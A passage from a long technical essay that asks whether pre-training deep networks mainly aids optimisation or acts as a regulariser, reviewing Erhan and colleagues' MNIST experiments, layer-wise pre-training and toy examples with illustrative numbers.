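# Does pre-training improve generalisation, or does it mainly act as a regulariser? How the claim has been tested in deep neural networks

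## What would it mean for pre-training to be a regulariser?

Pre-training means training a neural network on one task or dataset, then using the resulting weights as the starting point for training on another. For example, a network that has learned to sort a million photographs of everyday objects can be trained further to recognise bird species from a few thousand labelled photographs. Pre-training is routine for images and text, and today's large language models depend on it. It is less clear why it helps. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) argued that it acts mainly as a regulariser, meaning that it steers training towards solutions that work better on new data, and that any help it gives in fitting the training data is secondary. Researchers have since tested that view on images, time series, text and recordings of bodily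 signals, with results that support, narrow or contradict it. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the word "regulariser" in different ways.

### Weights, loss and error

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Given an input x, such as a photograph or a stretch of heart recording, the network computes an output f(x; w), which depends on the weights w. In the usual case each training example comes with a known correct answer, its label t. An error function E gives every wrong or hesitant output a penalty, and the training loss is the average penalty over the n training examples:

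L(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ E(f(xᵢ; w), tᵢ)

Training lowers this quantity by gradient descent. Each step computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the weights a little that way, wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ), where η sets the step size. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples. One full pass through the training examples is an epoch, and a run may last dozens or hundreds of epochs.

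A low training loss is useful only as a means to generalisation, which is good performance on examples that played no part in training. Researchers therefore divide their labelled data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for guiding choices such as how long to train, and a test set kept back for the final measurement. A network that does well on the training set and much worse on the test set has overfitted. Overfitting is a constant risk with deep networks because, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* explains, they can typically fit every training example, even when there are millions of examples or the labels are random. One old remedy is early stopping, in which the experimenter checks the validation error after each epoch and ends the run once the error has failed to improve for a fixed number of epochs.

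Gradient descent also needs a first set of weights, w₀. By default these are small random numbers, which is called random initialisation. Pre-training instead uses weights learned in earlier training. It is supervised if the earlier task had labels, as with ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. It is unsupervised if the earlier task used the inputs alone, for instance by training the network to restore a corrupted image or fill in a blanked-out piece of a time series. Training the pre-trained network on the task of interest is called fine-tuning, and doing the same training from random weights is called training from scratch. A fair comparison needs an architecture-matched baseline, meaning the same network with random weights in place of pre-trained ones, evaluated in the same way. As Erhan and colleagues stress, the loss function and the gradient-based procedure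 are then identical. Only w₀ differs, so any effect of pre-training must come from that difference.

### Four things a different start could do

Pre-training could have an optimisation effect, meaning that it helps gradient descent reach a lower training loss. The loss of a deep network, plotted over all possible weights, has many valleys of different depths, and gradient descent tends to finish at the bottom of the valley where it started. If pre-trained weights lie in a deeper valley than random ones usually do, the network fits its training data better, and test error may fall as a result.

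Pre-training could also leave the training loss unchanged, or even raise it, while confining training to solutions that generalise better. Weight decay, a familiar regulariser, does this by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which discourages large weights. Pre-training adds no such term, so if it restricts the outcome, it must do so less obviously, by starting gradient descent from weights w₀ that prevent it from reaching some solutions.

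Pre-training may instead supply features, which are internal detectors for things like edges, textures or rhythms, learned from data that the task of interest does not provide. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives the usual rationale for the unsupervised case, which is that some of the factors that explain how the inputs vary also explain much of the label. A network that has learned the regularities of photographs in general would then already have some of what it needs to tell a finch from a sparrow. On this view, pre-training helps because the weights retain information from the extra examples.

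Alternatively, pre-training might only save time. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) argued this for object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in a picture. They argued that a network trained from scratch takes longer because it must first learn edges and textures, but that it can match a pre-trained one given enough target data and training steps.

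These possibilities overlap. Pre-trained features only save time if the network would have learned them anyway from its own labelled data, but they can change the final result if the labelled data are too scarce to teach them. Features and restriction are also hard to separate, since Erhan and colleagues credit the features from unsupervised training with making the restriction useful. Pre-training can both supply features and regularise the same network, because the first describes where a benefit comes from and the second describes the form it takes. An experimenter can still test whether extra data matter by pre-training only on the examples that will be used for fine-tuning, as Pu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did in the main experiments of *Examining the Effect of Pre-training Followed by Fine-tuning on Time Series Classification*. Optimisation and regularisation can also occur together,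 which is why the dispute is over what pre-training *mainly* does.

### The strict and the broad sense

In the textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) define regularisation narrowly, as a change to a learning algorithm that is "intended to reduce its generalization error but not ...". They allow that training error may rise as a result. They describe regularisation as working by increasing bias to reduce variance. Variance is how much the trained network would change with a different sample of training data, and bias is a systematic lean towards some solutions, whatever the data. An effective regulariser reduces variance a lot and adds only a little bias.

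That definition depends on intention, but an experiment can only test effects. In a testable version of the strict sense, pre-training acts as a regulariser if it restricts the solutions that training can reach and lowers test error without lowering training error.

*Regularization for Deep Learning*, a survey by Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), calls the textbook definition "slightly restrictive". Its counterexample is weight decay in AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, where the penalty also reduced the training error, yet hardly anyone would deny that weight decay is a regulariser. The survey therefore counts any supplementary technique meant to improve results on the test set, and lists pre-training among those that work through initialisation. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) still uses the term broadly, including early stopping, transfer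 learning and all kinds of pre-training. *Deep Learning Basics*, a set of Princeton lecture slides by Liang, goes further and includes methods that "help the optimization", which would make the optimisation effect itself a kind of regularisation.

The AlexNet case is a fair objection to using the strict definition to sort techniques into regularisers and non-regularisers. It is a weaker objection to using the definition to describe what a technique does in a given case. Weight decay may regularise one network and help to optimise another, and there is no reason to expect pre-training to be more consistent.

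In the broad sense of "regulariser", saying that pre-training acts as a regulariser is the same as saying that it improves generalisation, so there is no need to choose between the two claims. They differ only in the strict sense, where the question is whether pre-training also lowers the training loss when it lowers test error.

Papers that seem to contradict each other do not always use "regularisation" in the same sense. Erhan and colleagues treat regularisation and optimisation as competing explanations and use training error to decide between them, which is the strict sense or close to it. Pu and colleagues explicitly adopt the more general definition. They look for regularisation in test accuracy, treat training loss separately as optimisation, and conclude that pre-training has no significant regularising effect, which they present as a contradiction of the 2010 paper. The difference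 in definition matters little here, because a technique that fails to lower test error is not a regulariser in either sense. But a paper that reports "regularisation" because accuracy went up may have found an optimisation effect.

He and colleagues mainly find that pre-training saves time. They use "regularisation" to mean a reduction in overfitting, and they deny that ImageNet pre-training automatically brings one. Yet one of their experiments shows the pattern a strict regulariser would produce. With only 1,000 training images, the network that started from random weights eventually matched the pre-trained network's training loss, but its average precision on unseen images was 3.5, against 9.9 for the pre-trained network (the scale runs to 100, and higher is better). A search for better training settings raised the from-scratch score to 5.4. They interpret the result as severe overfitting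 from a lack of data, which is no doubt right. The features account fits the result equally well, since ImageNet had contributed more than a million additional photographs.

The strict sense also has a weakness when networks are large. Dive into Deep Learning points out that if every network being compared reaches zero training error, the only way to improve further is to overfit less. An optimisation effect then cannot show up in the training error, so any gain in generalisation meets the condition "without lowering training error" by default. Calling pre-training a regulariser therefore requires separate evidence for the other half of the definition, that it restricts the solutions within reach.

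### What each account predicts

Erhan and colleagues worked out opposing predictions for the optimisation and regularisation accounts. The table lists these alongside predictions for the other two accounts. Entries that don't come from Erhan and colleagues are inferences from what each account claims. All comparisons are with the same network trained from scratch.

| | Optimisation effect | Regulariser, strict sense | Features from extra data | Speed only |
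|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss after full training | Lower | Same or higher | No fixed direction | Same |
| Test error at equal training loss | Same | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Effect of a larger network | Benefit follows difficulty of training, not size as such | Benefit grows; small networks may suffer | Benefit grows if small layers lack room for the useful features | No difference in final accuracy at any size |
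| Effect of more labelled data | Benefit lasts as long as training from scratch gets stuck | Benefit shrinks | Benefit shrinks as the labels come to teach the same features | No difference in final accuracy with any amount |
| First-epoch accuracy | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Higher | Higher |

If pre-training is a regulariser, it constrains the network, so its effect should depend on the network's size. A large network has spare capacity and can benefit from a constraint, but a small network is already constrained by its size, and a further constraint may rule out solutions it needs. If pre-training harms small networks, that is hard for a pure optimisation account to explain, but it does not favour the regulariser account over the features account. A narrow layer may have room only for the features that best describe the inputs, and these need not be the ones that predict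 the label.

More labelled data should make an ordinary regulariser redundant. As the training set grows, it better represents the whole population of examples, so training and test error converge and there is less overfitting to prevent. Erhan and colleagues nevertheless expected the benefit of pre-training to last, because the starting point would still determine which valley training ends in, however many examples followed. They accepted that the benefit would then appear in the training error too. Such a benefit is not regularisation in the strict sense, though they continued to call pre-training a regulariser.

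Comparing training losses can mislead if both runs end while the from-scratch network is still improving, because a mere advantage in speed then looks like an optimisation effect. He and colleagues similarly object that short training schedules make it hard to see what a from-scratch network can do. Pu and colleagues use first-epoch accuracy to measure convergence speed, but it does not show where either run will finish.

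The following example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the predictions. Suppose a botanist trains the same network twice on 2,000 labelled photographs of leaves, once from scratch and once after pre-training on 100,000 unlabelled ones.

| Epoch (invented data) | From scratch: training loss | From scratch: test error | Pre-trained: training loss | Pre-trained: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 58% | 0.90 | 35% |
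| 10 | 0.50 | 27% | 0.40 | 20% |
| 30 | 0.20 | 22% | 0.20 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 24% | 0.05 | 17% |

The pre-trained network is far ahead after one epoch, so pre-training saved time. But neither speed nor better optimisation can explain the difference in test error. At epoch 30 the two networks have equal training losses but test errors six points apart, and by epoch 100 the network trained from scratch fits its training data better but still does worse on new leaves.

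The botanist would have found an optimisation effect if the from-scratch run had stuck at a loss of 0.50 and an error of 27%, while the pre-trained run passed through the same pair of values on its way down to 0.05 and 17%. If the from-scratch run had also reached 0.05 and 17%, but 200 epochs later, pre-training would only have saved training time. The actual table shows the pattern of a strict regulariser, but the 100,000 additional photographs could have produced the same pattern by supplying features. To tell which explanation is right, the botanist would have to pre-train again on only the original 2,000 leaves and see how much of the six-point advantage remained.

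## What did the original experiments find?

The botanist had to pre-train again on the original 2,000 leaves to find out whether the extra photographs mattered. Erhan and colleagues built that control into their main experiments. They pre-trained each network, without labels, on the same images of handwritten digits that they later used for fine-tuning. Pre-training added no new images, so any benefit on those digits came from how it used the existing ones. The method they studied, then about four years old, trains a network one layer at a time.

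### Training one layer at a time

A deep network passes its input through several hidden layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In the networks of that period, the function was usually the sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is almost a straight line for sums near zero and flattens towards 0 for large negative sums and 1 for large positive ones.

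Before 2006, deep networks generally performed no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often performed worse. Few people published this because it was a negative result, as Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues recalled in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*. Erhan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the layers' dependence on one another. The lower layers must learn features that the upper layers need, while the upper layers are still learning to use them. Gradient descent adjusts all the layers at once, but each update accounts for the other layers only at their current weights. Poor lower layers are also hard to detect, because two large layers at the top can fit the training set whatever input they receive from below.

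Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, avoided the problem by training the layers separately, from the bottom up. Researchers call the procedure greedy because it finds weights that suit each layer alone, without regard to the layers still to come. For classification, it runs as follows:

1. Train the first hidden layer, without labels, to capture the regularities in the raw images.
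2. Fix its weights, pass every image through it, and treat the outputs as a new dataset.
3. Train the second hidden layer on that dataset in the same way, and continue upwards until every hidden layer has weights.
4. Add an output layer that gives a probability for each class, then fine-tune the whole network on labelled images by ordinary gradient descent.

Hinton and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their network had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights, and they fine-tuned it as a joint model of images and labels. It misclassified 1.25% of the test digits, compared with 1.5% for the best ordinary networks not tailored to the task and 1.4% for a support vector machine, the leading rival method.

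To train a single layer, they used a restricted Boltzmann machine. This is a model with one layer of visible units x, which hold the image, and one layer of hidden units h. It gives every combination of the two a probability:

P(x, h) ∝ exp(hᵀWx + bᵀx + cᵀh)

Here W holds the weights between the layers, while b and c are biases, constants that make individual units more or less likely to be on. "Restricted" means that units within a layer have no connections to each other. Given an image, each hidden unit can therefore turn on or off independently of the others:

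P(hᵢ = 1 | x) = σ(cᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ)

The same weights are also used to compute the probability of each pixel given the hidden units, P(xⱼ = 1 | h) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼhᵢ).

Training should make the real images more probable under the model. The exact gradient would require going back and forth between the two layers until their statistics settle, which takes too long. Contrastive divergence is a shortcut that stops after a few rounds, often only one. It sets the hidden units from a real image, reconstructs an image from them, and sets the hidden units again from the reconstruction. Each weight then changes by

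ΔWᵢⱼ = ε(⟨xⱼhᵢ⟩ for real images − ⟨xⱼhᵢ⟩ for reconstructions)

where ε is a step size and the angle brackets denote averages. A weight grows if its pixel and its hidden unit are on together more often with real images than with reconstructions, and it stops changing once the two agree. Since the formula for a hidden unit is also that of an ordinary sigmoid unit, the finished weights can go straight into a standard network. A stack of these machines is known as a deep belief network.

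Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, offered a simpler building block. An auto-encoder is a small network that turns its input into a hidden code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. If the code is at least as large as the input, the network can succeed by copying, and it learns nothing useful. Vincent and colleagues prevent this by damaging the input first. They set a fixed share of the pixels, chosen at random each time, to zero. With a share of 25%, for example, an MNIST image loses 196 of its 784 pixels. From the damaged image x̃ the network computes a code y = σ(Wx̃ + b) and a reconstruction z = σ(W′y + b′), and training minimises

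−Σₖ [xₖ log zₖ + (1 − xₖ) log(1 − zₖ)]

This penalty compares the reconstruction with the original image x, so copying the damaged image is not enough. The network has to fill in the missing pixels from the remaining ones, so it must learn which pixels tend to occur together. Images are damaged only to train a layer, and once trained, the layer passes undamaged images up to the next.

### Three explanations for the benefit

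Bengio and colleagues compared several ways of initialising a network with three hidden layers on MNIST. With random weights, it misclassified 2.4% of the test digits, compared with 1.9% for a network with one hidden layer. Layer-wise pre-training reduced the error to 1.2% with restricted Boltzmann machines and to 1.4% with auto-encoders. When they trained each layer greedily with labels, the error was 2.0%, so both the unsupervised objective and the layer-by-layer order mattered.

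Bengio and colleagues concluded that pre-training mostly helps optimisation, but these results gave little support for that, because all five networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, with training errors of 0.004% at most. They recognised this problem and argued that the large top layers were hiding poor lower ones. They tested this by shrinking the top layer to 20 units. Erhan's group later reran the experiment and got a different result.

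A different task, predicting the next month's return on cotton futures from 13 financial averages, gave their optimisation account better support. The network trained from scratch was wrong on 45.2% of the training examples and 43.0% of the test examples. Pre-training suited to continuous inputs lowered these errors to 35.7% and 35.8%. We would expect both to fall if starting from random weights had left the first network stuck during training.

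In a 2009 conference paper, Erhan, Manzagol and colleagues argued for regularisation instead, and two papers in 2010 extended the work under a shared title. Erhan and colleagues compared optimisation and regularisation with a third explanation, that pre-training merely gives the weights a better scale. Standard random weights were drawn uniformly from between −1/√k and 1/√k for a unit with k inputs. Weights this small keep sigmoid units on the nearly straight part of their curve, and pre-training makes the weights larger. If only this change in scale mattered, a better random distribution could replace pre-training.

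### Hundreds of runs on the same digits

Earlier comparisons had relied on one or a few runs per condition, so lucky starting weights could have decided the result. Erhan and colleagues first searched for good settings for each type of network at each depth from one to five hidden layers. They varied the layer size, the learning rates, the strength of weight decay and the share of damaged pixels, tried each combination from 10 random starts, and kept the combination with the lowest validation error. They then trained up to 400 more networks per condition, each with different random starting weights. The search included weight decay for networks both with and without pre-training, so any gain from pre-training was in addition to what weight decay could provide.

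With pre-training, the average test error fell steadily as the networks grew from one to four hidden layers, but without it, the error rose after two. The spread in test error across random seeds stayed roughly constant up to four layers in the pre-trained networks. In the others, it grew sharply beyond two layers, with more and more very poor runs. At five layers, the researchers could not train the networks without pre-training, and even the pre-trained ones got worse.

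The failure at five layers looks like an optimisation problem, since a network that never converges has had no chance to overfit. The narrower spread is harder to interpret. These runs shared the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, so the narrower spread is not a reduction in variance in the textbook sense. In the shorter 2010 paper, Erhan and colleagues accept that it supports the regularisation explanation but does not rule out the optimisation one.

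They also wanted to know whether pre-trained networks and networks trained from scratch arrived at different solutions. Comparing weights directly would be misleading, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes. They therefore recorded each network's outputs on the whole test set throughout training, and used two standard methods to plot each set of outputs as a point in two dimensions. They did this for 50 networks of each kind, all with two hidden layers.

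The networks with and without pre-training started in different regions of the map and stayed apart. The pre-trained networks occupied a much smaller region and became more alike during training, while the others became less alike. After about seven epochs, the individual paths within each group separated and stayed apart, which suggests that each run was heading towards a different local minimum. A two-dimensional map can distort distances, but this is still the study's most direct evidence that pre-training restricts which solutions training can reach.

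In deep belief networks trained on a larger set of digits, the pre-trained detectors in the first layer responded to pen strokes, those in the second to parts of digits, and those in the third to whole digits. After 7.5 million fine-tuning steps, the first-layer weights looked almost the same as before, and most of the visible change was in the third layer. Networks trained from scratch had recognisable local detectors only in the first layer.

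### Redrawing the weights at random

To test the weight-scale explanation, Erhan and colleagues pre-trained networks and recorded how the weights in each layer were distributed. They then discarded the trained weights and drew new ones at random from those distributions. The new starting weights had the right sizes in the right proportions, but the patterns that made groups of weights work together were gone. After fine-tuning, the test errors on MNIST were as follows, with the standard deviation across seeds:

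| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Small uniform random weights | 1.81% ± 0.07 | 1.77% ± 0.10 |
| Random weights drawn from the pre-trained histograms | 1.94% ± 0.09 | 1.69% ± 0.11 |
| Pre-trained weights | 1.41% ± 0.07 | 1.37% ± 0.09 |

With two hidden layers, the redrawn weights recovered about a fifth of the improvement, but the difference from ordinary random weights was not statistically significant. With one hidden layer, they performed worse than ordinary random weights. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how the weights fit together rather than on their sizes.

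However, the test covers only one alternative way of scaling random weights. The pre-trained distributions contained unusually many very large weights, and Erhan and colleagues mention that drawing such weights independently might be harmful. A different random scheme could have performed better than either of the two in the table. The result also doesn't show whether pre-training helps through optimisation or regularisation, since well-coordinated weights could help in either way.

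### Lower test cost at equal training cost

Erhan and colleagues regarded two results as their most compelling evidence for regularisation. For one of them, they followed 400 pre-trained networks and 400 trained from scratch at each depth from one to three hidden layers, measuring the cost on the training and test sets after every epoch of fine-tuning. The cost is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. It penalises correct answers given with low probability as well as wrong answers, so it continues to change after the classification error has reached zero.

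Plotting test loss against training loss compares the networks regardless of how long they trained. At the same training loss, the pre-trained networks had a lower test loss than the networks trained from scratch. Neither faster training nor better optimisation alone would produce this difference. Stopping the from-scratch networks when their test loss was lowest would not have eliminated it, provided the pre-trained networks also reached the same training loss at some point.

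Pre-training had a less consistent effect on the final training loss. In networks with two or three hidden layers, it did not generally lower the final training loss, and with large layers it raised it. This is the pattern expected of a regulariser in the strict sense. With one hidden layer, the pre-trained networks reached a lower training loss, and they also had a lower test loss than networks without pre-training at the same training loss. In these networks, pre-training appears to have improved optimisation and also to have had a benefit that better optimisation cannot explain.

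Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not account for the one-layer case. They suggest that each layer trained without labels may discard some information about the class, because its training objective does not require the layer to keep it. With more layers, fine-tuning would have more of this information to recover. A single layer would lose little, so fitting the labels would remain easy. This explanation would also help to explain why pre-training stopped working well at five layers, but they did not test it.

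Erhan and colleagues also varied how many layers they pre-trained in networks with three hidden layers. They pre-trained none, the first, the first two or all three, and initialised the rest randomly. On MNIST, each additional pre-trained layer improved generalisation but raised the training error after the same number of epochs. This pattern strengthens the case that pre-training acts as a regulariser in deeper networks. The results were less clear about which layers are hard to train. The researchers had expected most of the gain to come from pre-training the first layer or the first two, and found it with the first two but not with the first alone.

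### Large layers, small layers and ordinary penalties

The other result that Erhan and colleagues found most compelling was that pre-training helped networks with large layers at every depth and made those with small layers worse. They trained networks with 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 units per layer, with and without pre-training. The pattern was the same for denoising auto-encoders and restricted Boltzmann machines, and it also held on a second dataset, Shapeset, which consists of artificial 10-by-10-pixel images of triangles and squares.

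The researchers already expected large layers to have some advantage, because denoising was designed to make layers larger than their input useful. The harm to small layers was more informative, because a pure optimisation effect should not cause it.

The harm in small layers fits the features account as well as the regulariser account, since all the units in a small layer may end up encoding slant or stroke thickness, leaving none for the details that distinguish a 4 from a 9. To test this, Erhan and colleagues proposed measuring how informative each hidden unit is about the class as the layers grow. If the explanation is right, the best unit in a pre-trained network should be less informative than the best unit in a network trained from scratch when the layers are small, and more informative when they are large. They left the measurement to future work.

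If pre-training is a regulariser, an ordinary regulariser might achieve the same result with less computation. Erhan and colleagues trained networks from scratch with either an L2 penalty (weight decay), which grows with the sum of the squared weights, or an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of their absolute values. On MNIST, a small penalty could help, but much less than pre-training did.

Pre-training could still be a regulariser despite this result, because regularisers differ in which solutions they favour. A weight penalty favours small weights regardless of the images, while pre-training favours weights that describe the images well. How well weights describe the images is a better guide than how small they are if the things that make digits vary also help to identify them. But the comparison rules out the idea that the from-scratch networks lacked only a generic constraint.

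### When labelled data hardly run out

An ordinary regulariser should help less as the amount of labelled data grows. To test whether the same is true of pre-training, Erhan and colleagues used InfiniteMNIST, a program that generates new digits by slightly shifting and deforming existing ones. Loosli and Bottou, who wrote the original code in 2007, report in *The infinite MNIST dataset* that the program can supply about a trillion distinct images.

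The networks trained from scratch received 10 million labelled examples. The pre-trained networks received 2.5 million unlabelled examples and then 7.5 million labelled ones, so the total number of training steps was equal. Each example appeared only once, so the error on the next block of examples, measured before the network trained on them, could serve as a running test error.

The advantage of pre-training persisted as the number of training examples grew. It held for networks with one and three hidden layers and for both pre-training methods. With three layers, denoising auto-encoders did better than restricted Boltzmann machines. Without pre-training, three layers still performed worse than one, even with abundant data. The L1 and L2 penalties behaved as theory predicts for ordinary regularisers, and their best strength on this dataset was zero.

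The training error also differed from that on the ordinary dataset. After training, Erhan and colleagues measured the errors of two one-layer networks, one with pre-training and one without, on all 10 million examples. The pre-trained network made fewer errors throughout, even on the examples it had seen most recently. A constraint should make a network fit those recent examples less closely. The researchers accept that this result is consistent with an optimisation effect.

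Pre-training was not a regulariser in the strict sense on InfiniteMNIST, because it lowered training error as well as test error. But no method could have met the strict definition there. When every example is new, each training step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the error on unseen data, so reducing the training loss and improving generalisation are the same task. The amount of data can therefore change whether pre-training counts as a regulariser, even if it has the same effect on the weights on small and large datasets.

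Erhan and colleagues still call pre-training a regulariser, but concede that, if it is one, it is "certainly of a rather different kind". Near the end of the paper they admit that the apparent contradiction between regularisation and optimisation remains unresolved, and they turn from what to call the effect to how it works. That seems the right response to their results. The experiment shows that pre-training was not merely making up for a shortage of labelled data, because the networks trained from scratch had plenty of it and still reached worse solutions.

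Even that conclusion is limited, because every image in InfiniteMNIST is a deformed version of one of the same 60,000 training digits, and 10 million examples amount to about 167 versions of each. The advantage therefore lasted through training on new distortions of familiar digits, and it might have shrunk with 10 million digits from new writers. Erhan and colleagues also used only one random seed for these experiments, although their own results on MNIST had shown that deep networks trained from scratch vary a great deal between seeds.

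### Early examples and basins of attraction

Erhan and colleagues' explanation for both sets of results starts from the order of events in training. At first the weights are small, the sigmoid units are almost linear, and a small change in the weights can still send the network towards a different solution. As the weights grow during training, the units move onto the curved parts of the sigmoid, the loss surface around the network becomes more rugged, and gradient descent can reach fewer regions. Eventually the network is confined to one basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which gradient descent ends at the same minimum.

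Early examples therefore have more influence than later ones, because they help determine which basin the network settles in. When a network is trained from scratch, the basin depends on a more or less arbitrary sequence of labelled examples, so the network can overfit to the first ones even if the supply never ends. With pre-training, the unsupervised task determines the basin, and fine-tuning takes place within it. This basin may give a higher training error but a lower test error on a small dataset, while on a very large one, where the two errors converge, both are lower.

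To test the influence of early examples, they divided a training set of 10 million examples into ten equal blocks. They trained ten networks, each with a different random draw of the first block and the same other nine blocks, and measured how much the networks' outputs varied on a fixed test set. They then repeated this for each of the other blocks to see how strongly the final network depended on examples from each stage of training.

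Early blocks of examples had more influence than those in the middle. The last examples also had a strong effect, which Erhan and colleagues attribute to the constant step size, since no later steps followed to overwrite the most recent ones. Pre-trained networks varied less overall, and in particular the first labelled examples influenced them less than they influenced networks trained from scratch. This test is closer to the textbook notion of variance than comparing random seeds, because it changes the training data. The result is good evidence that pre-training reduces variance, at least in the networks with one hidden layer used here.

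The evidence for basins is weaker. Dependence on early examples shows that the order of training matters, but not that the network is trapped. Erhan and colleagues tested for trapping by moving the weights of fully trained networks a short way in both directions along seven random gradient directions. The training error rose on both sides each time, as it would near a local minimum. Seven directions are very few for a network with many thousands of weights, and the researchers call the minima "apparent" because they may have missed a narrow path along which the error falls.

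The journal paper is not entirely consistent about what was expected. It presents the lasting benefit on large datasets as a prediction of its hypothesis, but also calls this result perhaps the most surprising in the study. If the hypothesis was developed partly to explain that result, it needs to be tested on new data.

### Small images and sigmoid units

Erhan and colleagues caution that other datasets might have led to different conclusions. Their images were tiny, and digits are a favourable case for unsupervised pre-training. Bengio and colleagues point out that the classes in MNIST are well separated, so even without labels the images contain much of the information needed to tell the classes apart. But on a dataset about abalone, a shellfish, unsupervised pre-training barely helped their network. Its mean squared test error was 4.20 when trained from scratch and 4.19 with their better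 form of pre-training.

The type of task can also change which of the two effects is larger. Deep auto-encoders with a narrow middle layer compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Erhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which pre-training greatly reduced both the training and the test error of such networks, which they call a strong sign of an optimisation effect. They suspect that the narrow layer explains the difference from their own results, since their classifiers had none.

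Part of their explanation depends on sigmoid units, because it assumes that growing weights push the units from the straight part of the curve to the bent part. Rectified linear units, which became common later, output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one. Multiplying all of a unit's weights and its bias by the same positive number leaves its bend in the same place, so the argument about growing weights does not directly apply to them.

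Their networks were also fully connected, with every unit receiving input from every unit in the layer below. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over an image, have some knowledge of images built in and might need pre-training less. An undated lecture slide, *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*, reports a 2006 result by Ranzato and colleagues for such a network, trained with 600,000 additional distorted digits. Its error was 0.49% without pre-training and 0.39% with it, a difference of ten images on a test set of 10,000 digits. Bengio and colleagues consider differences on MNIST statistically significant if they are above 0.1 percentage points, and this one is right at that threshold. The slide gives no training errors, so the improvement could be due to regularisation or to better optimisation.

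## How can a starting point alone act as a regulariser?

Pre-training changes only the starting weights, so it can restrict where training ends only if different starting weights lead to different final weights. Erhan and colleagues formalise this by treating the starting point as a prior, a probability distribution that makes some weights more likely than others before any training on labels.

### A prior over basins

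Suppose the weights must lie in some bounded region. Gradient descent divides this region into basins of attraction R₁, R₂ and so on. Let vₖ be the volume of basin Rₖ, rₖ the probability that random initial weights land in it, and πₖ the probability that pre-trained weights do. If all points within a basin are equally likely, the prior at weights θ in basin Rₖ is

P(θ) = rₖ/vₖ from scratch, and P(θ) = πₖ/vₖ after pre-training.

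Erhan and colleagues define the regulariser as −log P(θ), so a basin that pre-training rarely reaches has a high penalty. The invented example below has two basins, and the probability that random weights land in each is proportional to its volume.

| Basin | Volume | Random start: probability | Random start: penalty | Pre-trained start: probability | Pre-trained start: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
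| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.08 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.50 |

If networks that finish in basin A have a test error of 2.0% and those that finish in basin B have a test error of 1.4%, pre-training lowers the average test error from 1.88% to 1.46%. The training loss could be the same in both basins.

Unlike weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, this penalty is constant within each basin. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and adding it to the loss would not change the path of the descent. It affects the result only through the choice of starting point, because the weights then stay in their basin and the penalty cannot rise.

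Erhan and colleagues warn that the formula is "just an illustration". They have no way to calculate the volumes or probabilities for a real network, and the basins depend on the training set. The formula is also hard to reconcile with their account of training, in which a small disturbance early on can still move the weights into a neighbouring basin. It also doesn't explain why basin B should generalise better. To explain that, they separately assume that features which describe the inputs well also help to predict the labels.

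*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that pre-training reaches a good basin in a simplified setting, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels. The paper replaces language-model pre-training with principal component analysis, a far simpler and more tractable proxy. The direction in which the unlabelled data vary most supplies the starting weights. Under certain conditions on those data, the starting weights reliably fall in a basin around the correct answer, and the rest of training stays close enough for the proof to hold.

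### One training example, three starting points

A starting point can determine the result even without separate basins. Suppose a model has two weights, f(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the true weights are (2, 0). The only training example is x = (1, 1), with label 2. The training loss is then (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², so any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly, and these minima form a continuous line.

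The gradient is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) · (1, 1). Its two components are always equal, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. For example, if training starts at (1.5, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the sum is 0.5 too low, so the gradient is (−1, −1). The first step leads to (1.6, 0.1) and the second to (1.66, 0.16). The steps keep shrinking, and the weights converge to (1.75, 0.25), where they add up to 2 and still differ by 1.5.

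| Start | Endpoint | Training loss | Squared distance from the true weights | Prediction for x = (1, −1), true answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0) | (1.75, 0.25) | 0 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | (0.25, 1.75) | 0 | 6.125 | −1.5 |

If x₁ and x₂ vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared distance equals the average squared error on new inputs. Starting at (1.5, 0) instead of zero reduces this test error from 2 to 0.125 with the same final training loss, so this starting point is a regulariser in the strict sense. Starting at (0, 1.5) restricts the outcome just as much but triples the test error compared with starting at zero.

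To see why, split the starting error, the true weights minus the start, into a multiple of (1, 1) and a multiple of (1, −1). The training example detects an error along (1, 1). It cannot detect one along (1, −1), because adding the same amount to w₁ as it subtracts from w₂ leaves the prediction unchanged. The three starting errors split as follows:

- From (0, 0): (2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1)
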